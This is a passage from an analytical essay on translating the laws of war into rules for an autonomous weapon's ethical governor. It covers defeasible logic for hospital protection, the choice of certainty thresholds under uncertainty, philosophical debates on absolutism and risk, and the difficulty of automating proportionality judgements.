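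An attacker may omit the ordinary warning to civilians when circumstances do not permit one, but may not cite military necessity to omit the warning required before a hospital loses its special protection. Even after the hospital loses that protection, the attacker must show that it meets the definition of a military objective, and the rules on proportionality and precautions still apply. To encode these rules, a programmer would need a chronological record of events, including whether the warning to the hospital reached anyone able to act on it.

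The 1999 protocol allows an attack on cultural property only if the property's function has made it a military objective and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage. An officer commanding at least a battalion must normally make the decision. A programmer can easily add a true-or-false statement for that officer's approval, but the machine cannot give the approval itself.

The hardest protections to encode are those that depend on what a person is doing. A soldier gains protection by surrendering, and a civilian loses it while taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC explains that the legal category of wounded and sick covers anyone who needs medical care, including newborn babies, but, unlike everyday usage, excludes people who go on fighting. Arkin's group included an instruction to treat a target as a noncombatant if it has "surrendered or wounded". Read literally, this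 protects an injured soldier who is still shooting and may miss a feverish one who has stopped. Writing "Surrendered" into a formula is much easier than building the component that determines whether someone has surrendered.

### Exceptions and defeasible rules

The prototype used propositional logic, which joins true-or-false statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". In this logic, adding facts cannot cancel a conclusion that already follows. If every hospital has protection and a building is a hospital, then that building has protection, even if gunmen inside it have ignored a warning. If a programmer adds a second rule that such a hospital has lost its protection, the two rules contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

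The usual remedy is to put the exception inside the prohibition:

Hospital AND NOT (HarmfulAct AND WarningGiven AND WarningUnheeded)

The governor could evaluate this formula, so propositional logic can express the rule. But every new exception means rewriting the original prohibition, and exceptions to exceptions make it hard to read and check against the treaty. It is also unclear what the machine should do when it has no information about a harmful act. Strictly, it cannot conclude that the hospital is protected, because it has not established that the exception is absent. Programmers often treat anything unreported as false, which keeps the hospital protected. But the same convention applied to "Surrendered" would leave a soldier unprotected if he raised his hands and nobody saw.

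Defeasible logic makes the default explicit. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of rule. The conclusion of a strict rule always follows from its conditions. A defeasible rule normally gives its conclusion, but contrary evidence can block it. A defeater can only block a conclusion and never establishes one of its own. When two defeasible rules conflict, a stated priority decides between them. The hospital rule could then look like this, with "⇒" meaning "normally implies":

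- *r*₁: Hospital ⇒ attack forbidden
- *r*₂: Hospital, harmful act, warning given, warning unheeded ⇒ attack not forbidden by *r*₁
- *r*₃: Hospital, harmful acts have stopped ⇒ attack forbidden

The priorities are *r*₂ > *r*₁ and *r*₃ > *r*₂. If the system knows only that the building is a hospital, only *r*₁ applies and the attack is forbidden. If all the conditions of *r*₂ are established, it lifts the prohibition, but the attack must still pass the remaining tests, including proportionality. If the gunmen leave, *r*₃ restores the prohibition. Rifles in the ward would normally count as evidence of a harmful act. If the system learns that staff took them from patients, a defeater can block that inference, though it doesn't prove that nothing else is wrong.

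*Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) describes this as a natural way to represent exceptions and exceptions to exceptions. Kaewsawee et al. (2026), in *PolicyKG*, call defeasible deontic logic, which adds obligation, permission and prohibition, the established response to standard deontic logic's awkward treatment of conditional exceptions. Classical tools remain an option. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) compares an approach built on classical logic with one in which new facts can invalidate earlier conclusions. The main advantage of defeasible rules is that a lawyer can match each one to a sentence of the treaty. Adopting them would not require a new architecture, because Arkin's group designed the governor so that others could replace its logic interpreter with a more sophisticated one.

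Rao and Breitegger report that some lawyers think repeated misuse can permanently turn a hospital into a military objective, though they themselves would not rule out renewed protection. Rule *r*₃ restores protection every time, so whoever writes it takes a side in a legal dispute that better logic does not settle.

### One prohibition with several readings

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues tested defeasible rules on a simulated robot arm in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026). They place this work in the ethical governor's lineage. The arm pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells. One rule put the centre cell off limits, and a higher-priority rule permitted entry when a sign turned green. The robot predicted where each push would leave the cube and discarded pushes that would break the rules.

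The exception worked as intended. The robot moved the cube into the centre at 7.4 per cent of opportunities when this was forbidden, compared with 53.5 per cent when the sign permitted it. Over 400 runs, the robot complied with the law 64.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for a version that ignored the rules. A version with perfect information about the cube's position complied 93 per cent of the time, so most of the remaining failures came from perception and prediction. Adding a four-centimetre margin around the cube raised compliance from 64.7 to 88.7 per cent, and the robot also completed its task more often. This supports the use of safety margins, although a margin in this experiment could not shift harm to anyone else.

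Waldner and colleagues then scored the same runs under different readings of "keep out of the centre cell". If only the cube's midpoint counts, and only when the planner observes it, the robot complied 97.8 per cent of the time. If no part of the cube may enter at any point on its path, it complied 65.5 per cent of the time. Both are reasonable readings of a very simple rule, and the engineers had to choose between them. "Near a cultural landmark" is more ambiguous, because the prototype's formula specifies neither a distance nor whether to measure from the soldiers or from the edge of the blast. Waldner and colleagues recommend that every rule come with the exact measurement its drafters had in mind, so that others can audit the engineer's choice.

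Encoded law can also be used to test machines. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) turns targeting rules into measures for scoring language models' military decisions. Translating a rule imprecisely does less harm in a test, because the mistake distorts a score rather than releasing a weapon.

### Schieman on abstract and layered rules

Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that following the law of war is much harder than it appears because people don't notice the skill they use to do it. Some rules are so concrete that anyone who understands them knows how to apply them, while others are abstract principles from which many concrete rules follow. The wording is often vague. For example, Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, and what it demands depends almost entirely on how strictly one reads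 "reasonable".

Rules also depend on one another. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", and lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, though a reader could hardly infer that from the sentence alone. Schieman adds that rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack vehicles that appeared to be giving medical care but lacked the protective emblem, which seems to defeat the purpose of protecting medical transport.

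The machine might not need these skills if people did the interpreting beforehand and gave it only narrow rules, which is how the governor works. This approach suits decisions such as which dams to protect, but lawyers cannot decide in advance what will be reasonable in unforeseen circumstances. In the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), the law professor Ashley Deeks proposes instead that lawyers help choose the facts an algorithm looks for, the algorithm make a prediction with a level of confidence, and military lawyers then apply the law. This is a sensible design for advising commanders, but it provides no rule for a machine that must act without them.

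Schieman considers another reply, that commanders need only machines that behave lawfully, whether or not the machines contain explicit rules. A system trained on examples of lawful attacks might manage this. He has some sympathy for the idea, but objects that such a system would at best learn something close to the ban on attacking civilians. Nobody could be sure that it had learned a categorical ban rather than one that holds only when other things are equal. He also doubts that learned systems could cope with unfamiliar cases, though this objection has weakened as models have improved. The possibility of hidden exceptions is still a reason to prefer written prohibitions like the governor's, which an inspector can read.

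### Matthias on who writes the constraints

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) objects to the comparison with a steam engine. The owner of an engine wants its governor to work, since an engine that runs too fast may wreck itself, but an armed force that wants to destroy a target has a reason to loosen the constraints on its weapons. Matthias argues that this clash of interests makes effective control impossible in Arkin's design. He also argues that the design fails to separate laws, rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules, and that it moves ethical decisions out of reach of public scrutiny.

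The charge of confusion is partly unfair, since the governor keeps the law of war and the rules of engagement in separate stores. But the confusion still occurs in the cultural property formula, which labels a programmer's safety margin as law. The design also has no place for moral rules that go beyond the law and the orders. Matthias stresses the role of conscience and dissent. A soldier can refuse a lawful order he believes is wrong, but the governor would allow the attack once its tests were satisfied.

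Armed forces already write the manuals and orders that restrain their own soldiers, and they have reasons to want those restraints to work, including discipline and the fear of prosecution, so "impossible" overstates the conflict of interest. Two-key permission makes casual tampering harder, but the published design does not specify who holds the keys, and the second key adds little protection if both holders answer to the same commander. Software makes the problem worse in one respect, because outsiders can read a published manual but may never see the distance a programmer chose for "near".

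*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes listing each autonomous system in an independent register and tying it to an identifiable legal person. Software would check the system's actions against machine-readable legal documents, including the mission plan for military systems. Investigators could then trace a constraint to the person responsible for it. The proposal still lacks empirical testing, and if a state at war ran the register, it would be supervising itself.

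### The argument from the halting problem

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, try to prove that no machine can always act morally. They rely on Turing's theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

In one thought experiment, an engineer who may be a saboteur delivers software for a railway switch. A robot must detain her if any input would make the software send a train towards a group of workers, and must otherwise release her. The robot can read the whole program, so it has enough information to determine which choice is right. For any program *B* and input *y*, however, the engineer could write switch software that receives an input of length *n*, runs *B* on *y* for *n* steps, and endangers the workers only if *B* stops within those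 steps. This software is dangerous for some input exactly when *B* eventually stops on *y*. A robot that judged all such software correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. In a military version, a drone inspects the autopilots of road convoys and must use force only against convoys whose autopilots terrorists have reprogrammed.

The proof is valid but has little bearing on the governor. It concerns a machine that must judge every possible program. The governor's formulas combine a finite number of true-or-false statements, so a computer can always work out the result. Englert and colleagues concede that the hard cases may be rare and artificial, and they do not claim that a human would do better. The theorem also does not rule out a cautious machine. A drone that used force only after finding proof of sabotage would never attack a harmless convoy,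 though it might let a dangerous one go.

Their practical recommendation has lasted better than the thought experiment. They want producers to supply a specification, the software, and a machine-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. The halting problem does not prevent this, because developers can write software with such a proof in mind. The proof could establish that the governor blocks every attack for which the cultural property formula is true, but lawyers would still have to read the formula alongside Article 53 and judge whether the two mean the same thing.

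## Applying absolute prohibitions when the facts are uncertain

A ban on attacking civilians clearly applies to a person the attacker knows to be a civilian, but it does not directly settle whether the attacker may target someone who is 95 per cent likely to be a combatant. The governor's formulas contain only true-or-false statements, while its sensors supply probabilities, so someone has to decide how probable a statement must be before the machine treats it as true.

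### Certainty scores

In Arkin's design, the perception system gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty score, λ. This score must reach a threshold, τ, which is set before the mission and can differ by class. If λ is below τ, the robot can try to gather better evidence.

The published proportionality algorithm does not take the combatant score λ as an input. Once λ reaches the threshold τ, a target that barely passed is therefore treated the same as one that is almost certainly a combatant. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the estimate of civilian harm omits a chance of up to 5 per cent that the target is a civilian.

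Each class needs its own threshold, because civilians are endangered both when the system wrongly labels someone a combatant and when it fails to recognise a hospital. The threshold should be high for labels that expose people to attack and low for labels that protect them. If the 95 per cent threshold also applied to hospitals, the ban on damaging them would not cover a building that was 60 per cent likely to be one.

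A certainty score is also different from a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of combatants and 95 per cent of civilians in an area with 100 combatants and 9,900 civilians. It will label 95 combatants and 495 civilians as combatants, so a person labelled a combatant has only a 16 per cent chance of being a combatant. If a designer entered the classifier's accuracy as λ, most of the attacks would be against civilians.

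A classification can be correct by luck. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) imagines a soldier in a tank who holds fire because a usually reliable data feed shows civilians in front of a building. The enemy has faked the feed, but real civilians happen to be there. The soldier is right, but would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. Devitt suggests that a drone that normally checks its cameras against a human operator and outside intelligence may have to withdraw if it loses contact with both. A threshold on λ alone would not make it withdraw, so a designer would also need a rule for how many independent sources must support the score.

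### How much doubt protects a person

The two presumptions of civilian status in Additional Protocol I differ in their wording. In cases of doubt, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian" under Article 50(1), whereas an object such as a school "shall be presumed" not to be in military use under Article 52(3). In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts trace the difference to the drafting conference, where delegates removed "presumed" from Article 50(1) partly to avoid confusion with the formal presumption that protects captured fighters until a tribunal rules on their status. Nasu and Watts conclude that soldiers have the more modest duty of acting honestly on the information they have and not on speculation.

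The presumption for objects in Article 52(3) does not cover means of transport or communication facilities, because these are not ordinarily devoted solely to civilian purposes. The presumption therefore does not apply to a truck of uncertain ownership, although Article 50(1) still applies to the people inside it.

Neither article states how much doubt triggers the rule. Nasu and Watts report that Britain applies it only in cases of "substantial doubt". Under its military manual, Norway weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The United States long rejected any presumption, arguing that it would demand more certainty than war allows and would encourage defenders to hide among civilians. In 2023 the Pentagon reversed this position in its law of war manual, requiring commanders to presume that people and objects were protected unless the available information indicated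 that they were military objectives.

Nasu and Watts object that this goes further than the Protocol, because the American presumption applies even when nobody is in doubt. In practice it may be less demanding than they fear. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication, the change's effect depends on how decision-makers may overcome the presumption. When the U.S. Department of Defense announced the revision, it stressed that commanders could still act quickly on good-faith assessments. If a little information is enough to "indicate" a military objective, the presumption is easy to rebut.

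A soldier can apply "substantial doubt" without putting a number on it, but the governor needs a value for τ. If any doubt protected a person, τ would have to be 100 per cent and the machine would never fire. The British reading allows a lower value but doesn't specify one. The Norwegian reading would make τ vary with the importance of the target. The American revision sets the machine's default before it has evidence. The governor already applies that default by holding fire below τ, but the revision doesn't give a value for τ.

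### The threshold as a choice between errors

Let *c* be the harm of killing a civilian by mistake and *m* the harm of letting a combatant go. If the probability that a target is a combatant is λ, attacking has an expected harm of (1 − λ)*c* and holding fire has an expected harm of λ*m*. Attacking has the lower expected harm when λ is greater than *c*/(*c* + *m*). A threshold of 95 per cent is therefore right for somebody who thinks that mistakenly killing a civilian is 19 times as bad as letting a combatant go. The ratio is 99 to 1 for a threshold of 99 per cent and 4 to 1 for a threshold of 80 per cent.

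The only reason to set the threshold τ below 100 per cent is that holding fire also has bad consequences, so the system depends on a judgement about results before it checks any prohibition. A deontologist may reply that the threshold expresses the respect owed to people who may be civilians, and that nobody has put a value on their lives. This may well be true of the motive, but respect for civilians alone would require a threshold of 100 per cent. The published design mentions no two-key protection for τ, although lowering it would weaken the ban on attacking civilians for every target in the mission.

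The choice looks different over many attacks. If each of 100 strikes is on a single person who is 95 per cent likely to be a combatant, and the errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one civilian is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. The expected number of civilians hit is five. Before any one strike, the commander can say that the target is very probably a combatant. Before the whole series, the same commander can be almost sure that the machine will aim at civilians and kill them. The governor does not count these deaths as collateral damage either, because it has classed the victims as combatants. (Uncertainty about how many bystanders an attack will harm is a separate problem, which belongs to the proportionality weighing.)

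### Jackson and Smith's objection

Philosophers have mostly debated absolute prohibitions using cases whose outcomes are known, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that the resulting principles are hard to extend to risk. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith use this difficulty to argue against absolutism, the view that some acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever good they would do.

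If an absolutist forbids every act that might violate a prohibition, almost nothing remains permissible, but if she forbids only acts that are certain to violate it, the prohibition almost never applies. Treating a violation as infinitely bad and multiplying by its probability doesn't solve this, because a tiny fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite, so a one-in-a-million risk would count as heavily as a certainty. The natural alternative is a threshold like the governor's, which forbids an act only when the risk of violation exceeds a limit.

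Jackson and Smith argue that thresholds produce contradictions. Tarsney (2018) sets out their example in detail in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are about to trigger separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier above it. The moral theory requires you to shoot a deliberate killer but absolutely forbids you to shoot someone who innocently endangers others, and you cannot tell whether either skier intends to kill.

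Suppose the theory allows up to a 5 per cent risk of killing an innocent person, and each skier independently has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Each shot is within the limit, so you ought to shoot the first skier and you ought to shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 per cent. This exceeds the limit, so you ought not to shoot both, even though the theory requires each shot.

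The theory requires each shot rather than merely permitting it. This matters because two acts can often be permitted separately but not together, without any contradiction. A man with ten pounds, for example, may buy either of two ten-pound books, but not both. The governor is more like the skier case than the book example, because it attacks whenever a target passes all its tests. Suppose it finds two vehicles, each with a 4 per cent chance of being civilian. If the control software proposes two separate attacks, both pass a 5 per cent limit. If it proposes one bomb for both vehicles, a governor that calculated the combined risk would block it. Whether the people in the vehicles live would then depend on how a programmer divides the scene into targets.

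### Limits on whole plans

One way to remove the inconsistency is to apply the limit to a whole plan. In a machine, this would be a risk budget. Each strike would use part of it, and the governor would block further strikes once the total risk reached the limit. To keep the chance of hitting any civilian below 5 per cent over 100 equally risky strikes, the probability that each target is not a civilian would need to be about 99.95 per cent, compared with 97.5 per cent for two strikes.

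The designers would have to decide what counts as a plan. A daily budget allows 30 times as much risk in a month as a monthly budget of the same size, and 50 aircraft with separate budgets can together take 50 times the risk that one commander approved. Aircraft on the same operation would need a shared record of the risks taken, which is hard to maintain when communications fail.

A risk budget could limit either the probability of hitting any civilian or the expected number of civilian victims. After 100 strikes at 95 per cent certainty, with independent errors, the probability of hitting at least one civilian is already so close to 100 per cent that another 100 strikes barely change it, though they double the expected number of victims from five to ten. Correlated errors can make the probability misleadingly low. Suppose all 100 targets are trucks of one type, and there is a 5 per cent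 chance that the software has mistaken a farm vehicle for a military one. The expected number of errors is still five, but the chance of making any error is only 5 per cent. Under a budget for the probability of a violation, this system would count as far safer, even though its one mistake could destroy 100 civilian trucks. Counting expected victims avoids both distortions, but it requires adding up harms as a consequentialist would.

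A budget can also make what is permitted depend on past risks. Tarsney objects that one person could be forbidden to take a risk that another may take, only because the first has used up more of a lifetime allowance. Lazar (2016), in *Anton's Game*, makes a related complaint about the "proportionality budget" that other philosophers have proposed for wars. This budget is fixed at the outset, and no further sacrifices are permissible once it runs out, which Lazar considers too severe. A machine could use up its allowance on early strikes against doubtful targets and then be unable to stop someone who is almost certainly an attacker.

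Even so, a risk budget seems useful as an extra limit, because it would make commanders consider the total risk across strikes, which the individual scores don't show. It could not replace the threshold for each target, because Article 50(1) protects each person whose status is in doubt. Unused risk from earlier strikes cannot justify attacking someone who is probably a civilian.

### Judging each person or each choice separately

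In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply that the contradiction disappears if the prohibition is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. The first skier can object to a 4 per cent risk of being shot while innocent, but the risk to the second skier does not strengthen the first skier's objection. Each risk is below the limit, so you may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two.

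A machine built this way would need a separate certainty score for each person in a target, rather than one score for a whole convoy. This would solve the problem of the two vehicles, because dividing or merging attacks would no longer change the answer. The machine would also need to track repeated risks to the same person. Someone who faces an independent 1 per cent risk of a mistaken attack on each of 30 days has a 26 per cent chance of suffering at least one, and could reasonably object. But nobody in the series of 100 strikes can object to more than a 5 per cent risk, so the five expected deaths give no one a further objection.

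Tarsney also judges risks separately, but for each choice rather than each victim, and tries to derive the threshold from stochastic dominance instead of picking one. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, but would rather go to a match. The possible results, from best to worst, are keeping a real promise, going to the match when you made no promise, painting when you made no promise, and breaking a promise. If the chance that you promised is at least 50 per cent, painting dominates, so you must paint. Below 50 per cent, painting no longer dominates, because the match is more likely to give you one of the two best results.

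This offers a reason for the number, but a 50 per cent limit is far too permissive for lethal force. Tarsney concedes that a judge should worry about a 49 per cent chance of punishing an innocent person, and presents the result as a minimum standard that other principles may make stricter.

Tarsney argues that you may shoot both skiers, because you face two choices even if you carry them out with one bullet. But if the only shot available is a single bullet through both, you face one choice with a 7.84 per cent risk and may not shoot. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive. By this reasoning, an armed aircraft would be permitted to attack both vehicles if it carried two missiles, but not if it carried one large bomb.

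Tarsney sets out an argument against absolutism that also challenges the separation between choices. Most people would allow someone to run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten. If so, a thousand people may each do this for different groups. It then seems that one person may do it a thousand times, or all at once with a thousand buttons or a single master button. Together, the thousand risks carry a 99.996 per cent chance of killing someone innocent, and the expected number of deaths is ten. It is a small step from there to allowing someone to kill exactly ten innocent people for certain, which an absolutist must forbid. Tarsney thinks the absolutist's least bad option is to insist that a thousand choices differ morally from one.

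That defence works better for a thousand soldiers, who each decide separately on the evidence in front of them, than for a thousand copies of a machine. The officer who sets τ for a fleet makes one decision that covers every strike, which is much closer to pressing the master button.

### Discounting risk by its size

Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that absolutist theories can guide people under risk if they ignore sufficiently small chances of wrongdoing. But Lazar points out in *Duty and Doubt* that whether a chance counts as small depends on how one divides the possibilities. If a machine ignores every possibility below 2 per cent, a 4 per cent chance that the target is a civilian stops the attack. If its classifier splits the same 4 per cent into 1 per cent chances of a farmer, a driver, a medic and a journalist, the machine ignores all four and does not stop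 the attack.

Lazar instead proposes weighting a reason by the probability that it applies. A 4 per cent risk of killing a civilian has 4 per cent of the weight of certainly killing one, and two such risks together have 8 per cent. Nothing changes abruptly at 5 per cent, so dividing the attack makes no difference.

The theory remains deontological because some reasons are agent-relative, meaning they have special force for a particular person. For example, your reason not to kill is stronger than your reason to prevent others from killing. Lazar also thinks that killing an innocent person is a more serious wrong the more likely it was that the victim was innocent, because taking a greater risk of killing an innocent person shows greater disrespect.

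A machine built on this account would have to use λ throughout the procedure, and its designers would have to put numbers on the wrong of killing a civilian and on the value of each target. If a civilian's death is 19 times as bad as letting an ordinary combatant go, the threshold is 95 per cent. For a target ten times as valuable, it is 19/(19 + 10), or about 66 per cent. If the wrong grew with the risk, as Lazar proposes, the threshold would fall less far, but a sufficiently valuable target could still justify a considerable chance of killing a civilian. Tarsney therefore thinks this approach gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* that even absolutism can answer its critics with orthodox expected utility theory, which ranks options by their probability-weighted value.

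On Lazar's account, an act may also be judged as part of a series rather than alone if it is necessary to the series and the series is justified as a whole. A governor that receives one proposed strike at a time cannot determine whether a strike meets these conditions. It would need the commander's plan, including which later strikes depend on this one and what the operation would achieve if it stopped halfway.

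A designer who wanted to keep a real prohibition could use discounting but also require a minimum certainty, such as 90 per cent, however valuable the target. Above that minimum, the machine would weigh the remaining risk. Because the minimum is a threshold, the designer would again have to decide whether it applied to each person, each strike or the whole campaign.

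## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Even an attacker who is certain that a target is an enemy tank may not destroy it if the expected incidental harm would be excessive. In *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, the philosopher Zając (2023) follows the lawyer Daniele Amoroso in dividing the application of this rule into three judgements: estimating the collateral damage, assessing the anticipated military advantage, and deciding whether the damage is excessive relative to the advantage.

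The proportionality rule concerns what an attacker can expect beforehand. A commander who expected two civilian deaths on good evidence has not broken the rule if twenty people die. Launching an attack that is expected to kill an excessive number of civilians breaks the rule even if the bomb fails to explode.

Zając argues that different people, or a person and a program, can make the three judgements separately. Generals already rely on analysts for damage estimates, and lawyers and philosophers judge hypothetical attacks even though few of them could calculate the blast effects. If he is right, a designer can automate one judgement and leave the others to people.

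### Estimating the harm

An estimate of incidental harm starts from a weapon, a target, a place and a time. Zając asks, for example, whether a 2,000-pound bomb dropped on a bridge would bring down an inhabited building nearby. The result is a rough number of dead and injured and a description of property damage. Zając calls this work "physics, not ethics". Armed forces already use software for it, and he reports that even sceptics about autonomous weapons accept that a machine could produce the basic estimate.

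An estimate of civilian deaths depends on how many people are present as well as on the physics of the blast. Suppose a blast model correctly predicts that anyone inside a certain building has a 10 per cent chance of dying. If 40 people live there and half of them are at home, the expected number of deaths is two. If 200 displaced people are sheltering there, it is 20, though the blast model is equally accurate in both cases. American planners have used tables of typical population density to estimate how many people are present, but such tables are likely to be least reliable when people have fled their homes.

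Planners must also decide which figure to take from an uncertain estimate. Suppose one attack will almost certainly kill five civilians. Another has a 95 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 5 per cent chance of killing 100, because the building next to the target may be a shelter. The average is five deaths in both cases. If the limit is ten deaths, a program that checks the average approves both attacks, but a program that checks every outcome with at least a 5 per cent chance rejects the second. The treaty's phrase "may be expected to cause" does not settle which program is right.

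The harm also cannot be measured in a single unit, because the rule covers deaths, injuries and damage to property together. Zając doubts that anyone can say exactly whether maiming five people is worse than killing one, or whether one death is worse than making twenty families homeless. He adds that we would think someone was insane if they accepted making seven families homeless to save a life but refused to accept eight. A program that reports a single harm score has to contain answers to such questions, usually where its users cannot see them. It would be more honest to list deaths, injuries and property damage separately.

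### Deaths from a lost power supply

Some of the harm from an attack is indirect and arrives days or weeks later. Lawyers call these consequences reverberating effects. Zając imagines a strike on a bridge that also damages a nearby power plant. The city loses electricity for several days, phone batteries run down, and people die of treatable conditions because they cannot call an ambulance. He insists that these deaths count ethically, though he accepts that some lawyers read the existing law differently.

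In a paper for Chatham House, Gillard (2018) counts incidental harm only if the attack causes it and the attacker could have expected it. Deaths from a resulting blackout can meet both conditions. According to Sari, the ICRC warned in 2024 that some recent interpretations leave out long-term effects and define military advantage with "increasing generosity". An army that did both would judge fewer of its attacks excessive, even if the attacks stayed the same.

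Zając proposes storing a list of essential infrastructure in the machine and restricting attacks on anything in or near the listed sites. Programmers could also tell the machine to assume that damage to a listed site causes many further deaths, or to treat all such damage as disproportionate. The last option turns part of the weighing into a prohibition. A simple list cannot distinguish a substation that supplies empty warehouses from one that supplies a hospital without a generator.

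Software that models a whole power network might help estimate the indirect civilian harm from a strike. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, considers an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. A program could model the load on the grid, simulate different outages, and project the consequences for homes, pumping stations and hospitals. Energy companies already use such tools, though armed forces have published little about their own. The expected death toll could depend heavily on the projection. Suppose, using invented figures, that the strike itself would kill two people and the outage would affect 400 who rely on powered medical equipment. The expected total is six deaths if 1 per cent of those 400 die, and 22 if 5 per cent die.

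Geairon argues that these models change how the law applies without changing its wording. A commander without a simulation has wide latitude to say that the effects of a blackout were too uncertain to anticipate, but a simulation makes those effects foreseeable, so they count against the attack. This gives a commander who wants to attack a reason not to run the model. The duty to take all feasible precautions arguably counters this incentive, at least where the tool is available and there is time to use it.

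Missing data can also make a model misleading. Geairon notes that datasets from war zones often omit improvised repairs, alternative networks and the informal routes by which aid arrives. These gaps can lead the model to overestimate or underestimate harm. An improvised repair would shorten a blackout that the model predicts will last a week, while a strike on an unmapped track could stop food deliveries that are missing from the model's data. The loss of a school is even harder to represent, because much of the harm is interrupted education and the loss of a community centre or temporary shelter.

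Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, argues that armed forces have a moral obligation to improve commanders' predictions of good and bad effects whenever possible, but that AI brings its own uncertainties. Both points favour using predictive models and presenting their results as a range of outcomes, with a list of what the models leave out.

### Advantage depends on the plan

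The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, which Zając quotes, limits military advantage to gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces. An assessment of advantage therefore starts from positions, casualties and equipment, but their value depends on what the commander intends to do next. Zając gives the example of a single tank that blocks a road. Destroying it matters a great deal if the road is to be the main route of a major offensive, but may matter very little if the commander has chosen another route.

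The military value of destroying a tank depends on the commander's plan, which sensors cannot detect. A governor that used only sensor data could identify the tank perfectly and still be unable to estimate that value, so better sensors would not solve the problem.

Two of the lawyers Zając cites, Yoram Dinstein and Maziar Homayounnejad, conclude that advantage depends on the attacking commander's state of mind. Zając agrees that advantage depends on the commander's plan, but thinks the plan has to meet the standard of a reasonable commander. A commander who overvalues a useless position does not gain permission to kill more civilians. Zając reports Adil Haque's observation that commanders tend to overestimate the advantage of the moves they prefer, so a program that accepted the commander's figure without question would leave the most likely source of error unchecked.

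Rank also affects what people know. A tank crew may attack because the enemy tank could kill them, or because destroying a vehicle worth millions justifies using an $80,000 missile. A general may know that the same vehicle is holding up an offensive. Homayounnejad therefore wants senior commanders to assess advantage, and thinks their subordinates should halt an attack on their own initiative only when the collateral damage would be extreme. This is a problem when only the subordinate or the machine can detect that a bus has just stopped beside the target.

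The proportionality rule requires a commander to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage of the particular attack. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) criticises Israeli experts for weighing that harm against "the survival of the state" instead. If national survival counted as the advantage of every attack, hardly any harm would be excessive. But the rule does not require anyone to consider the total harm from many attacks. A hundred attacks that are each expected to kill five civilians may each be lawful, even though together they are expected to kill 500.

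War-gaming programs might eventually quantify military advantage by estimating, for instance, that destroying a bridge would raise the chance of holding a town from 60 to 70 per cent. Zając thought in 2023 that such a program was far off and perhaps undesirable. Even with a reliable program, the commander would still face the hardest part, deciding how many civilian lives a gain of ten percentage points could justify.

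### No exchange rate

Values are incommensurable when no common unit measures both. Lives and tactical positions seem incommensurable, and the law provides no rate for converting one into the other. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* points out that the proportionality rule still requires an attacker to assess the value or weight of the advantage.

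Some comparisons are possible without a common unit. If an expected harm is excessive for an anticipated military advantage, then any greater harm is also excessive for that advantage, and the same harm is excessive for any smaller advantage. Zając believes that reasonable people would agree on a few fixed points. For example, in most circumstances, killing 100 civilians to destroy one tank is excessive and killing one is not. Killing 150 would then also be excessive. But these two judgments don't settle the cases from 2 to 99, and they can't be applied to a bridge until someone has ranked its military value against the tank's.

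Deciding what counts as "excessive" is a separate difficulty, which remains even when both sides consist of lives and the numbers are known exactly. Zając asks whether it is acceptable to kill three enemy soldiers if two civilians will also die and nothing else is at stake. He thinks it might be acceptable in fierce urban fighting but not in most other circumstances, though he doubts that it would ever break the law.

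The Lieber Institute article quotes Michael Schmitt's view that the rule is not "a scale resting at equilibrium", so harm that slightly outweighs advantage need not be excessive. On this reading, a machine that somehow measured harm *h* and military advantage *m* in the same unit, and blocked every attack with *h* > *m*, would be stricter than the law. Blocking only attacks with *h* > *rm*, for some *r* above 1, would be closer to the law, but the treaty gives no value for *r*.

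In some defence software, "proportionality" refers to an easier task than weighing civilian harm against military advantage. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German sensor manufacturer and a research institute, describes assistants that recommend stronger countermeasures as a threat becomes more immediate. In one scenario, an operator asks whether an enemy armoured vehicle near a school is an eligible target, and the assistant answers that it is not, because standing procedures rule it out. The assistant applies a rule about nearness without estimating how many children are at risk or the military value of destroying the vehicle. The white paper leaves the final decision to a human, but an operator who trusted the word "proportionality" might believe that the software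 had already done the legal weighing.

### Tables and approval thresholds

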